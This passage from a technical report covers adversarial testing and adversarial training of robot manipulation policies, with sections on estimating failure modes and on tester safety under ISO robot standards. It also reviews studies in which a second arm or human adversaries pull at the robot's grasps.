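If people and automated methods both search the same policy for failures, researchers can estimate the total number of failure modes from the overlap between the two sets of findings. Ecologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate animal populations. They mark and release some animals, then later check how many in a second catch carry marks.

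Suppose the testers find 12 failure modes and the search finds 10, and 4 of them are the same. The testers found 4 of the search's 10 modes, which suggests that they find about 40% of all modes. If their 12 modes are 40% of the total, the total is about 30:

N ≈ (12 × 10) / 4 = 30

The two sides found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different modes between them, so about 12 would remain unknown.

This estimate is rough because it depends heavily on the small number of shared modes. It would be 40 with 3 shared modes and 24 with 5. Scorers can cause such a change by treating two similar failures as one mode or as two. The ten repeats of each card also matter. If 2 of the testers' 12 modes were accidents that don't recur, and neither was shared, the estimate would drop from 30 to 25.

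The formula also assumes that the two methods find failure modes independently. In practice, some failures are easy for both to find. Imagine a policy with 40 failure modes, of which 10 are easy to find and 30 are hard. If each method finds 80% of the easy modes and 10% of the hard ones, each finds about 11, and about 6.7 of those are the same. The estimate is then 18, less than half the true number. The team would already have found about 15 modes and might wrongly conclude that its work was nearly done.

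The estimate is too high instead if people and the search can find different kinds of failure. Suppose 20 modes appear only when somebody moves something during a rollout, 20 appear only with strangely shaped objects that the search can create, and both can find the other 10. If each finds half of the modes it can reach, each finds 15, and they have about 2.5 in common. The estimate is then 90, although only 50 exist.

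A team can reduce the second error by applying the formula only to modes that both sides could have found, as in the contest limited to starting scenes. It can't easily correct the first error, so a low estimate is weak evidence that few failures remain. The policy also has to stay the same during both searches. If developers fix some failures after the first search, the second side can't find them, which would make the estimate too high.

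### Combining people and algorithms

In all four methods, people decided which numbers, conditions or objects the algorithm could change. Teams can divide the work in other ways too. In *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) argue that automation should build on the skills of human red-teamers, not replace them. Their essay is about language models and includes no experiment, but its suggestion that programs generate variations of attacks written by experts would suit robot testing well.

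For example, once a tester has found that tapping the shelf makes the robot drop the cup, an algorithm could try hundreds of taps in simulation, varying their strength, location and timing, to find which ones cause a drop. The tester would then repeat a few of them on the physical arm, including some that the simulation predicts are harmless.

Automated search can also run first, with testers then recreating its failing scenes on a physical table and interfering further. If a policy struggles when the cup stands near the edge of the shelf, a tester can start there and slide the cup a little. This saves robot time, but testers who begin with the algorithm's findings may stop looking elsewhere, so the team should let some of them work without seeing the findings.

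The Crucible data are weak evidence for which combination is best. Users who relied only on automation solved 76.9% of their challenges, users who mixed automated and manual sessions solved 63.1%, and users who worked only by hand solved a smaller share. The mixed group may include many people who switched to automation after failing at a hard challenge.

People and computers can also question a robot's plan before it moves. In *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning*, Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues (2025) work on a model that lists the situations a robot might meet and the actions it can take. ChatGPT acts as the red team. It lists possible results of each action, challenges the assumptions behind it, and asks broader questions, such as whether independent sources describe failures in that kind of work. It then proposes changes to the model, and a researcher narrows them to between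 two and five at each stage.

After five rounds of the chatbot exercise in each of eight imagined settings, from a lunar habitat to a household, a planning program solved 87.5% of 400 tasks that included possible failures. When the team ran ten rounds in one setting, the exercise began to repeat itself at about the sixth. Physical robots responded safely to hazards in 10 of 12 trials. Both errors occurred because a colour detector missed hazards under some lighting, a problem that the questions about the plan had not fixed.

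The questions that Sheetz and colleagues asked could help a tester prepare, although they did not test a learned manipulation policy or compare their mixed team with people or chatbots working alone. The action "grasp the cup" relies on the cup being where the last image showed it, being light enough to lift and not being held by anyone. A tester could turn each of these assumptions into a disturbance. RoboART's edited photographs couldn't reveal the effect of making the cup too heavy or, unless a hand is already in view, of someone holding it.

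## Protecting the people who stand near the robot

In an ordinary evaluation, the operator can set out the objects and step back before starting the arm. An adversarial tester has to reach into the arm's path during the rollout, perhaps a dozen times an hour, to do things like pull a cup out of the gripper.

The tester is also trying to provoke behaviour that nobody has seen before. People can learn the path of a factory arm that repeats the same movement, but a learned policy may move the arm somewhere new when a hand covers the cup, and even its developers can't reliably predict where. Zhou and colleagues found that the learned policies in *HARP-Bench* collided with the simulated person in 10–21% of rollouts.

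The arm may be acting on an old image, and at 25 centimetres per second it can travel 1.25 metres during a five-second action chunk. A clean record gives only limited reassurance, because by the rule of three, 300 pushes without an injury are still consistent with a true injury rate of nearly 1% per push.

### What the industrial standards cover

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers the safety of people who work near industrial robots in its main safety standard, ISO 10218, and in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification on robots that share a workspace with people. The new edition of ISO 10218 includes the shared-workspace requirements that used to be in ISO/TS 15066, according to the foreword to its second part (ISO, 2025). ISS, Serbia's standards institute, still lists ISO/TS 15066 as published, with a decision to revise it dated June 2025.

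The two documents agree on how hard a robot may hit or press a person. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) found in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that the 2025 edition kept the method for limiting contact unchanged. The method is now in an annex that offers guidance, while the annex on keeping a distance is binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard. The contact limits still matter in practice because the new edition requires companies to measure collision forces and pressures, as Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*.

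Manufacturers sell some arms as "collaborative", with rounded edges and built-in force sensing. Zanella and colleagues note that the 2025 edition uses the word only for a whole application, which includes the tool, the objects and the task. An arm that can safely hand parts to a worker may therefore be unsafe when it holds scissors and a tester is trying to confuse it.

ISO (2016) tells people who install a robot to consider an operator's reflexes and any misuse, intentional or not. In an adversarial test, the tester's job is to interfere with the robot, so the risk assessment has to treat interference as normal use and cover what happens when it goes on all day.

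ISO 10218 also assumes a workplace that keeps the public out and admits only working adults. Nguyen and colleagues sent operators to set up robots in homes, parks and food courts, where those conditions often did not hold.

### Keeping a distance

One standard protection is to stop the robot before a person can reach it. ISO calls the smallest distance allowed between a person and any dangerous moving part the *protective separation distance*. It changes with speed, because a faster person or a faster robot closes the gap sooner. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot Arm* gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

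S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Suppose an arm moves towards the tester at 0.25 metres per second. Its safety system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm takes another 0.3 seconds to stop. The tester approaches at 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walking pace that is commonly assumed. The values for C and Zd are also assumed.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sh | How far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops | 0.64 m |
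| Sr | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 0.025 m |
| Ss | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.04 m |
| C | A margin for how far a hand can reach in before the sensors detect it | 0.10 m |
| Zd | Uncertainty about the person's position | 0.05 m |
| Zr | Uncertainty about the robot's position | 0.0001 m |
| S | Total | about 0.85 m |

The hand accounts for 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 metres, three quarters of the total. If the robot moved at 1 metre per second and still stopped in 0.3 seconds, the total would rise only to about 1.04 metres. Stopping sooner matters more, since each tenth of a second cut from the stopping time removes 16 centimetres of the person's movement alone. A quick reach can be faster than a walk, and at 2 metres per second the hand would account for 0.80 metres.

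A tester has to reach the gripper to pull a cup out of it. A system that enforced the separation distance would stop the arm while the tester's hand was still about 85 centimetres away, so the trial would test only the safety system. The same would happen if the tester tried to slide the cup by hand when the gripper was ten centimetres from it. Both disturbances require the tester to be inside the separation distance, so the team needs another form of protection.

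### Long handles and mechanical testers

The simplest alternative is for the tester to stay outside the required distance and reach in with a tool. In the example, a pole that puts the tester's hand a metre from the gripper leaves 15 centimetres to spare, but if the arm moves at 1 metre per second, the hand is 4 centimetres too close. The team has to measure from the robot's nearest moving part, which may be its elbow, and needs a sensor or a barrier to keep the tester from leaning in.

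The robot can grip a pole or push it back towards the person holding it, so the tester should hold it loosely beside the body, never in line with the chest or face. A pole also looks different from a hand in the camera image. A team that wants to know how a policy responds to hands can show the robot a hand from outside the arm's reach, or make a separate empty-handed gesture with the arm slowed down.

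Using machines to disturb the robot can keep people out of the arm's path. Turntables, conveyor belts and hidden threads can't wrestle an object out of a gripper, but a second robot arm could. It could also record how hard it pulled, which a person can't do reliably. A tester could steer the second arm from behind a barrier and still react to what the robot does, though remote control is slower and clumsier than working by hand.

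### Limiting the force of a collision

If a hand has to be near the gripper, the remaining protection is to make sure that a collision can't do much harm. ISO distinguishes two kinds of contact. In *quasi-static* contact, the robot can clamp a body part, for example by pressing a hand against the table. In *transient* contact, the body part is free to recoil. Zanella and colleagues explain that contact shorter than half a second generally allows at least twice the force, because tissue tolerates a short load better. These are the commonly quoted force limits from ISO/TS 15066, in newtons:

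| Body part | Clamped | Free to recoil |
|---|---|---|
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N |
| Face | 65 N | no limit given, so no impact is acceptable |

A force of 140 newtons is roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, and 65 newtons is the weight of less than 7 kilograms. The limits come largely from a study that measured when 100 healthy adults began to feel pain, so they may be wrong for a child or for someone with a hand injury. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) calls most of the specification's limits preliminary because they rest on unverified data from the literature.

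To turn a force limit into a speed limit, Zanella and colleagues treat the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. The spring stands for the skin and flesh. If F is the force limit, k the stiffness of the spring, and mR and mH the masses of the robot and the body part, the highest safe speed before impact is

v = F × √(1/mR + 1/mH) / √k

Suppose the arm has 18 kilograms of moving parts and carries 1 kilogram. ISO/TS 15066 counts half the moving mass plus the load, or 10 kilograms. If a hand weighs 0.6 kilograms and has a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, the arm may hit it at up to about 1.36 metres per second when the hand is free to move. A hand trapped between the arm and the table can't recoil, so its mass is in effect infinite, and the force limit drops to 140 newtons. The highest safe speed is then about 0.16 metres per second. The new ISO 10218 defines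 reduced speed as at most 0.25 metres per second, which would be too fast for the trapped hand in this example.

The calculation covers only the impact. If the motors continue pushing afterwards, the force can keep rising, so the robot also needs a force limit that stops the arm on contact. The specification's shortcut for estimating the robot's mass can be wrong too. Zanella and colleagues report that it is often too cautious but can understate the danger in some arm positions. A laboratory should therefore drive the gripper into a force gauge at the planned speed, in the positions where it might hit a hand.

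A force limit may not be enough if the contact area is small. Zanella and colleagues warn that grippers, tools and sharp objects concentrate the force. If skin tolerates 200 newtons per square centimetre, a gripper that closes with 70 newtons is harmless when the force is spread over one square centimetre. An edge that touches only a quarter of that area would press with 280 newtons per square centimetre, which is above the limit. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* cites a similar effect in impacts on the shoulder muscle, where the threshold was about 168 newtons for a wedge and 272 for a cylinder. The survey found no standard for the pinching and crushing hazards of robot hands with several fingers, although testers put their own fingers among the robot's when they pull an object out of such a hand.

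These limits belong in the robot's controller, outside the learned policy. The survey describes a training method that reduced the cumulative cost of safety violations by 83.6%, but a tester would still be exposed to the remaining violations and might be good at provoking them. The survey reports that practical deployments combine learned policies with fixed speed and force limits and zones the robot can't enter.

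### When cutting the power makes things worse

An emergency stop usually makes an arm bolted to a table safer, because its brakes lock it in position. But if the arm has pressed a tester's hand against the table, the locked brakes keep the hand trapped. The 2025 edition has a section on moving a robot without drive power, and a team should practise this before anybody reaches in.

A humanoid has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so it may fall when somebody cuts its power. As a rough guide, the top of a rigid rod 1.3 metres tall that tips over from standing hits the floor at about 6 metres per second. A robot that folds at the knees would land more slowly, but it could still fall on the tester. When something goes wrong, it may be safer for the robot to stop its arms while it keeps balancing, or to lower itself to the floor before it switches off. For a manipulation test, the team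 can attach the robot to an overhead frame with a slack strap that catches it if it falls. The strap makes the emergency stop usable again, although it may slightly change how the robot moves.

Industrial standards offer little help here. According to a proposal for a new standard, hosted by the British standards body BSI, the existing ones leave out the hazards of robots that must actively balance. ISO is drafting ISO 25785-1 to fill the gap, and in June 2026 national standards bodies were reviewing a committee draft. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, reports in *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that the work began in July 2025 and is scheduled to take three years, so a finished standard is unlikely before mid-2028.

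The draft covers only the robot itself. A second part, on installing such robots for a particular use, is to follow. The draft excludes robots that an operator moves entirely by remote control, and any use outside industrial workplaces, so many public demonstrations will fall outside it even after ISO finishes it.

### Reported incidents

Public reports of humanoids endangering people offer little evidence. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (September 2026) describes a viral video in a few sentences. The robot, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was supposed to copy human movements. The article suggests a malfunction but includes no statement from the institute, so the cause is unknown. It also leaves unclear whether the remote could stop the robot. If it could, the kick took away the engineer's means of stopping it, which is a good reason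 to keep a second stop control out of the robot's reach.

*Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) describes the other video, in which a Unitree G1, a humanoid that weighs about 70 pounds, does a spinning kick at an event in China's Xinjiang region and hits a boy in the stomach. The boy collapsed but was not seriously injured. The article, published in June by the magazine Vice, is a comic retelling of a clip on Reddit. According to its subtitle, engineers said the robot was working "as intended", but the text names no engineer and gives no source. If that is true, the robot can hurt someone standing within reach of its leg without malfunctioning.

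In November 2025, Robert Gruendel sued Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots for handling objects, in a US federal court. Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, alleged that it had dismissed him after he warned executives that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also claimed that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure replied that it had dismissed him for poor performance, and called his allegations falsehoods that it would disprove in court.

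Gruendel had inside knowledge and a financial interest in the outcome, and Figure has an interest in denying his account. A complaint alone can't settle who is right. The alleged damage is still relevant to testers, who could confirm or rule out that kind of danger by measuring the robot's contact forces, without waiting for a court.

The cases can't show how often humanoids injure people, since nobody has counted the tests and demonstrations that went well. None of these cases was a test in which a person tried to make a robot fail at handling an object.

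### A protocol for the tester's safety

A team can write the safety rules on a second card, next to the one that describes the disturbance. This example card is for the cup test on a table-mounted arm. A team should replace its numbers with ones based on measurements of its own robot.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| People | One tester, and one watcher who does nothing except watch and hold the emergency stop |
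| Speed | The controller limits the arm to 25 cm/s, and to 15 cm/s wherever it could press a hand against something |
| Force | The arm stops on contact, and the team has measured the impact in the positions it will use |
| Zones closed to the robot | The 30 cm of table nearest the tester, and everything beyond the edge |
| Zones closed to the tester | Between the gripper and the table or shelf, and inside the open gripper. The head stays behind the table edge |
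| Method | A pole for slides, and a bare hand only for pulls that need one |
| Objects | An empty plastic cup, and no glass, blades or hot liquids |
| Clothing | Safety glasses, and no loose sleeves, lanyards or rings |
| Before each session | Test both stop controls and rehearse how to free a trapped hand |

The speed cap usually has to be low enough for the worst collision that could happen at the workplace, which at a table is often a trapped hand. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* describes this as typical practice in manufacturing and notes that it makes the robot work more slowly. The cap can also change test results. A policy that learned from faster demonstrations may behave differently when the controller slows the arm, and a slower arm gives the tester more time to interfere. The team should therefore run the nominal rollouts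 under the same cap and publish the cap with the results.

The speed cap also affects whether the watcher can prevent a collision. If the watcher takes half a second to react and the arm then takes 0.3 seconds to stop, an arm moving at 25 centimetres per second travels about 16 centimetres before stopping, and one moving at 1 metre per second travels about 65 centimetres. A watcher can therefore cut short a collision with a fast arm but will rarely prevent one.

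The tester can also hold a *three-position enabling device* in the free hand. The arm moves only while the switch is half pressed, so it stops if a startled tester lets go or squeezes harder. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition requires this device in an optional high-speed mode for checking programs.

Some tests should have no one within the robot's reach, including trials of harmful commands and the trials in which Zhang and colleagues laid a knife on the target object.

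### Consent, review and stopping

The consent form for testers from outside the laboratory should explain that the robot may move unexpectedly, describe the worst injury the team considers plausible, state who pays for treatment, and cover the video recordings. The team should ask these testers about conditions that make the contact limits unreliable, such as reduced feeling in the hands or medication that causes easy bruising. Children should not take part, because the contact limits are based on data from adults.

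If the team studies the testers as well as the robot, for example by measuring how they learn or whether they can recognise a policy, the testers are probably research participants. A university would then normally require approval from its ethics board before the first session. A company without such a board can ask an independent one. Employees need some of the same protection, because it is hard to refuse a manager. They should be able to decline, or stop partway through, without giving a reason.

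Paying testers a bonus for every robot failure gives them a reason to reach further into the arm's path late in the session. An hourly wage removes that incentive, and regular breaks reduce the risk from fatigue.

The team should write its stop rules before testing starts, when nobody is tempted to finish one more rollout. A rollout ends at once if either person says "stop", if the arm enters a closed zone, or if something breaks. Any unplanned contact with a person ends the whole session, even if it doesn't hurt. Somebody who isn't running the test then watches the recording and decides whether to continue, and under what limits. The team should tell the ethics board about any injury to an outside tester.

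The results should also include stopped rollouts. Counting them all as failures would penalise a policy for the tester's mistakes, but discarding them would make a policy that often lunges at the tester look better than it is. The team can report the stops for each policy separately, and someone who doesn't know which policy was running can judge from the video whether the robot or the tester broke the rule.

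## Adversaries that train a robot to grasp better

The pushes and pulls that expose a weak grasp can also help a robot learn a better one if it experiences them during training. Most of the evidence concerns grasping, where the usual measure of success is too lenient.

### Why lifting is a weak test

A robot can practise grasping without help. It closes its gripper on an object, lifts, and uses a sensor in the gripper to check whether it is holding anything. Its learning program then becomes more likely to repeat grasps that passed the check.

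Suppose the arm picks up a wooden spoon by the tip of the handle. The spoon hangs at an angle and a light knock would dislodge it, but the sensor detects it between the fingers, so the grasp counts as a full success. A firm grasp near the middle gets the same score. Once the robot has learned to grasp the tip, the score gives it no reason to switch to the middle, and more practice mostly produces more weak grasps.

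An adversary adds a second test by shaking or pulling the spoon after the lift. The grasp at the tip now usually fails and the grasp in the middle usually holds, so the two have different results in the robot's practice records.

### A second arm that snatches

Pinto, Davidson and Gupta (2016), in *Supervision via Competition*, built adversaries of this kind on a two-armed Baxter robot. One arm learned to grasp using a neural network, which estimated from patches of a camera image the chance that a grasp at the centre of each patch would work at each of 18 gripper angles.

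A *shaking adversary* moved the arm that held the object, choosing from 15 combinations of hand position and direction. A *snatching adversary* used Baxter's other arm to grip the object and pull, choosing from 36 combinations of place and angle. A separate neural network for each adversary learned which action was most likely to dislodge the object.

The training had four steps, and the robot repeated the last three:

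1. The grasping network learned from 40,000 earlier attempts, using only the lift signal.
2. The robot grasped an object. If it succeeded, the adversary tried to dislodge the object.
3. The adversary's network learned from whether the object fell.
4. The grasping network learned from a stricter score, which was 0 for a failed grasp and otherwise

score = 1 − α × (the adversary's highest estimated chance of dislodging the object)

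The constant α sets how much the adversary's chance of success lowers the reward for a grasp. If α is 0.5 and the adversary's best action has an estimated 80% chance of breaking the grasp, the reward is 0.6. If that chance is 10%, the reward is 0.95.

The team cut the gripping force from 35 to 7 newtons during this training to give the adversary a better chance. Even so, shaking dislodged only about 500 of 2,400 successful grasps, and snatching only about 200 of 700.

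Pinto and colleagues then tested the grasping network on ten unfamiliar objects, with ten attempts each. The full-force test also used rubber fingertips and ten times as many image patches.

| Training | Success at 7 N | Success at full force |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 47% | 68% |
| Shaking adversary | 58% | 80% |
| Shaking, then snatching adversary | 65% | 82% |

The network trained without an adversary learned from 56,000 attempts, slightly more than the others, so extra attempts don't explain the adversaries' advantage. If the lifts were independent, a gap as large as the one between 68% and 82% would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The difference between 80% and 82% is two lifts in a hundred, too few to show that snatching added anything to shaking.

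In these tests, a lift of 30 centimetres counted as success and nobody pulled at the objects. The results therefore show that competing with an adversary improved ordinary grasping, but they don't show how well the robot would resist a person. The robot also got worse at grasping some objects. At full force, it lifted a hand tool only 6 times after adversarial training, instead of 10, but a water gun 8 times instead of 3.

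### Twenty-five people at a keyboard

In *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a person acted as the adversary. On a screen, a simulated Baxter robot tried to grasp an object. If it succeeded, the participant pressed a key to pull the object in one of six directions. The team set a fixed force for each object, chosen to dislodge an unstable grasp but not a stable one.

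The robot's reward was

r = R_robot − α × R_human

where R_robot is 1 if the robot grasps the object, and R_human is 1 if the person then pulls it away. Otherwise each is 0. This leaves three cases:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| The robot fails to grasp the object | 0 |
| The robot grasps it and the person fails to pull it away | 1 |
| The robot grasps it and the person pulls it away | 1 − α |

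The choice of α can change which grasp the robot prefers. If a grasp succeeds with probability p, and the person then breaks it with probability h, the average reward is

p × (1 − αh)

Suppose grasp A lifts the object 90% of the time but loses 80% of lifted objects when the adversary pulls, while grasp B lifts it 70% of the time and loses 20%. Without an adversary, the average reward is 0.90 for A and 0.70 for B. With α at 0.5, it is 0.54 for A and 0.63 for B, so the robot should learn the firmer grasp. If α were below about 0.34, A would still have the higher reward.

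Pinto and colleagues used the adversary's estimate for its best action, but the robot in this study learned from the result of a single pull. A weak grasp therefore earned the full reward if the participant pulled in the wrong direction.

Duan and colleagues recruited 25 people and assigned five to each of five objects. They told the participants to make the robot fail as often as possible, but did not say that it was learning from them. After ten practice pulls, each participant faced 45 grasp attempts, which took about ten minutes.

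A script then tested each trained robot on 50 grasps and applied a force in a random direction after each grasp. For comparison, the team also trained the robot without an adversary and with a simulated adversary that learned by trial and error which pulls worked. In the table, "lifted" is the percentage of attempts in which the robot grasped the object, and "held" is the percentage in which it also withstood the random force. The figures for human adversaries are averages over five participants.

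| Object | Human: lifted | Human: held | Simulated: lifted | Simulated: held | None: lifted | None: held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 67 | 40 | 60 | 38 | 14 | 4 |
| T-shape | 64 | 47 | 76 | 54 | 52 | 34 |
| Half nut | 40 | 36 | 42 | 38 | 40 | 36 |
| Round nut | 72 | 46 | 54 | 50 | 80 | 40 |
| Stick | 93 | 67 | 64 | 54 | 50 | 18 |
| Average | 67 | 47 | 59 | 47 | 47 | 26 |

Training against a person was significantly better than training without an adversary, whether or not the test included the random force. The advantage was largest for the bottle and the stick. The robot could lift both without a firm grasp, so the lift signal was least useful for them. For the half nut, training against each of the five participants gave exactly the same result as training without an adversary. Duan and colleagues attribute this to the nuts' curved parts, where a gripper easily finds a stable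 hold, so an adversary has little to correct.

They urge caution about the statistics because the effect of the training method depended so much on the object. The comparison is also weak because each object had five human-trained robots but only one robot for each of the other methods. A second run without an adversary might have found a better grasp for the bottle, but the study can't show how likely that is.

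### Why people did no better than a program

Duan and colleagues expected the participants to outperform the simulated adversary because people can see where an object is badly held. The two groups' results did not differ significantly, and their robots held the object equally often on average.

One explanation is that adversaries often didn't need knowledge. Almost any pull would take a badly held bottle out of the gripper, so pulling at random would work nearly as well as pulling thoughtfully. The stick, however, usually came loose only when somebody pulled it along its length. Some participants found that direction immediately, while the simulated adversary wasted attempts on other directions. People also had their largest advantage with the stick.

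Some participants also stopped attacking. One began to help the robot, writing that certain pulls seemed challenging for it, "so after some time I didn't apply that perturbation again". A team that wants human adversaries should therefore check the log of their pulls for this change.

In a harder version, the five objects appeared at random in varying positions, and one of the researchers acted as the adversary for 200 attempts. After this training, the robot lifted objects 52% of the time and held them 34% of the time, compared with 28% and 22% after training with the simulated adversary. This suggests that a skilled person helps more when the robot has more to learn. But the adversary was an expert who knew the study's purpose, and each kind of training was run only once.

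None of this was a physical test, and the participants could pull in only six directions with a force that the team had chosen. They could not twist or wiggle the stick or gradually pull harder, and no hand blocked the robot's camera. A script applied the test forces, so the study gives no success rate for a trained robot against a person. Its results are evidence about human judgement as a training signal, which is narrower than evidence about human interference.

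### Moving the target during simulated training

Dong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *HyperSim*, trained a policy in simulation and then had a person interfere with the physical robot. They used a motion planner to generate simulated recordings of successful tasks. When the gripper came close to the target, the simulator moved the target 2 to 20 centimetres along each axis of the table and turned it to a random angle, so the planner had to work out a new approach. The simulator did this at most three times per recording, to keep the movements smooth and reasonably short.

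The changes were random, so this "adversary" didn't look for the policy's weaknesses. It mainly filled the training data with situations that ordinary recordings lack, in which the arm has nearly reached its target and must aim again.

The team fine-tuned π0 on simulated recordings and 35 human demonstrations. The physical robot, a Galaxea R1 humanoid, had to move an object such as a plug from a deep bin to a neighbouring one. During each trial, a person abruptly moved the plug. The team tested each policy on the same 20 starting scenes.

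| Simulated training recordings | Gripper reached the moved target | Task done at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Target stays still | 30% | 25% |
| Target moves | 80% | 60% |

With 20 rollouts per policy, a gap as large as 25% versus 60% would arise by chance about 5% of the time. The gap in reaching the target is much less likely to be due to chance, so the best-supported conclusion is that the policy learned to aim again.

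Some of the gap probably existed before anyone interfered. When Dong and colleagues trained π0 only on simulated recordings and did not disturb the plug, moving targets in the training data raised first-attempt success from 45% to 60%. They report no undisturbed result for the policy in the upper row of the table, so it is impossible to calculate how much the interference itself lowered success. The experiment also covers only one task on one robot.

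### Interfering while a person demonstrates

A person can also disturb the objects during demonstrations. In *Adversarial Data Collection* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025), one person steered the robot while another moved the fruit when the gripper came within 15 centimetres, or changed the instruction after the grasp. The robot's training data therefore included the demonstrator's reactions to these changes.

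The team trained one version of π0 on 80 disturbed demonstrations and another on 120 ordinary ones. They then moved the fruit or its container during physical tests, with ten trials per task. The policy trained on disturbed demonstrations averaged 88% success, and the other never succeeded.

That zero is weak evidence about interference, because the disturbed tests used the whole table while the ordinary demonstrations kept the fruit near the middle. The policy trained on those demonstrations also failed every time the fruit started elsewhere and nobody touched it. A fairer control would use ordinary demonstrations with equally varied starting positions, to show whether the second person contributed more than variety. The policy trained on disturbed demonstrations had a perfect score at the same table height without interference, so its 88% is better evidence that it could cope with moving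 objects.

Recording took about 53 minutes for the disturbed demonstrations and 50 for the ordinary ones, but the disturbed ones also needed a second person. Huang and colleagues point out that this person needs less skill than the demonstrator and doesn't have to act all the time.

*Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (Kshitiz, Hu et al., 2026) measures what the adversary adds to demonstrations by counting the different moves they show from one place to another for each object. In a simulated packing task, both ordinary and disturbed demonstrations showed a cracker box on the table and in three trays. The ordinary ones showed three different moves between these places and the disturbed ones showed seven, because the adversary kept putting packed items back. Across all objects and the same number of recorded hours, the disturbed demonstrations showed 85 different moves and the ordinary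 ones 54.

After this training, π0.5's success rate across twenty simulated packing tasks was 69.7%, against 54.7% after training on ordinary demonstrations. On long tasks unlike those in training, the rates were 57.6% and 39.2%. Kshitiz and colleagues associate the gains with useful retries and steady progress through the last stages of a task. They found similar improvements on three physical robots, which packed groceries, took apart LEGO structures and folded clothes.

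### Learning from corrections

Many developers let the robot make its own mistakes and have a person correct them. *DAgger*, a method from 2011, runs the learned policy and has an expert label the action the robot should have taken in each state it reached. In its successor, *HG-DAgger*, the expert decides when to intervene. *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026) describes both, along with *DART*, which adds errors to the expert's movements during demonstrations.

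Corrections address mistakes the policy makes, whereas an adversary may prepare it for events that never happen. However, Kshitiz and colleagues argue that corrections are tied to one policy's mistakes and may be less useful for the next version.

A policy that imitates a whole recording of a mistake and its correction may learn the mistake too. For *SpaceDex* (2026), operators deliberately dropped objects or hit the edge of a shelf in about 5% of demonstrations, then showed how to recover. To avoid teaching the mistake, *RePO-VLA* (Liufu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cuts such recordings where the recovery begins and first trains only on the second part. It later trains on the whole recording but labels the mistake as worthless and the recovery as valuable. The method raised average success under interference from 20% to 75%. An outside adversary avoids much of the problem because the arm itself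 doesn't make the mistake.

People are also inconsistent about when to step in. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of failures by π0, five times each, and asked them to mark when they would intervene. More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. According to *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025), an abrupt switch from policy to human control can itself disturb the robot, especially while it is pushing against something.

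In *Robotic Data Inoculation* (2026), a learned program adds its own movements to those of a human demonstrator, who has to correct any that go wrong. Unlike an adversary, the program learns to help the task succeed, but its errors still produce recordings of the demonstrator recovering from them. Interference during training may therefore be useful mainly because it creates awkward states, whether or not anyone intends to cause failure.

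Some policies withstand interference without training against an adversary. *RL-100* (2025) describes policies that learned by trial and error on physical robots under normal conditions. When people pulled, dragged or tapped the objects, the policies still succeeded in 90–100% of trials, on tasks that included folding towels and boxes. Practice on a real robot probably produces many slips and misses, so these policies may not have needed an adversary.

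### One adversary's habits

A robot can learn to resist its adversary without learning to hold things well. In Duan and colleagues' study, one participant kept pulling the stick outwards until the robot could resist, then switched to pulling it to the right until the robot could resist that too. If the participant had never switched, the robot might have remained vulnerable to pulls to the right.

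The trained robots' performance differed by participant. On the T-shape, robots trained by two of the five people withstood the random force in 60% and 62% of attempts, while robots trained by the other three withstood it in 28% to 42%. This difference may partly reflect chance in training, but a team that used only one adversary would not know whether that person was one of the more effective ones.

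Tests often repeat the training disturbance, which hides the problem. Dong and colleagues moved the target in both training and testing, as did Huang and colleagues. A stricter test would use a different person and a kind of interference absent from training. For example, if the policy in the cup test learned from cups that slid away, the team could test it by holding the cup's base or tilting the cup. Results can vary greatly even among disturbances that only move an object. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), a policy trained on human corrections picked up a spoon in 80% of trials in which a person moved the spoon. But moving a decorative knot just before the grasp reduced success on another task by 47%, mainly because the gripper failed to close.

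### When the adversary always wins

An adversary is informative only if it breaks some grasps more often than others. In the earlier example, suppose the person is strong enough to break every grasp. With α at 0.5, grasp A gets a reward of 0.45 and grasp B gets 0.35, so the robot again prefers the one that is easier to lift. With α at 1, both get zero, so the robot has no incentive to grasp.

The same happens if an object has no secure grasp. In Pinto and colleagues' test at 7 newtons, every version of the robot failed all ten attempts to grasp a ring-shaped toy. At full force, with rubber fingertips, every version succeeded ten times. The toy needed a better gripper setting, which adversarial training could not have supplied. Goel and colleagues, who also examined fine-tuning on their deformed objects, would face this limit with any shape that the gripper can't hold.

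Teams therefore start with an easier task. Pinto et al. and Duan et al. both began with a robot that could already grasp. *ClutterDexGrasp* (2025) also started with an easier task, but used cluttered scenes instead of an adversary. A robot hand that trained in clutter from the start never succeeded, while one that had first learned to grasp in general reached an 87% success rate in the same training time. *HumanoidNDM* (2026), a study of humanoid movement, found that the best size of disturbance depended on how strongly the policy responded to it, and that large disturbances could hinder learning near the end of training.

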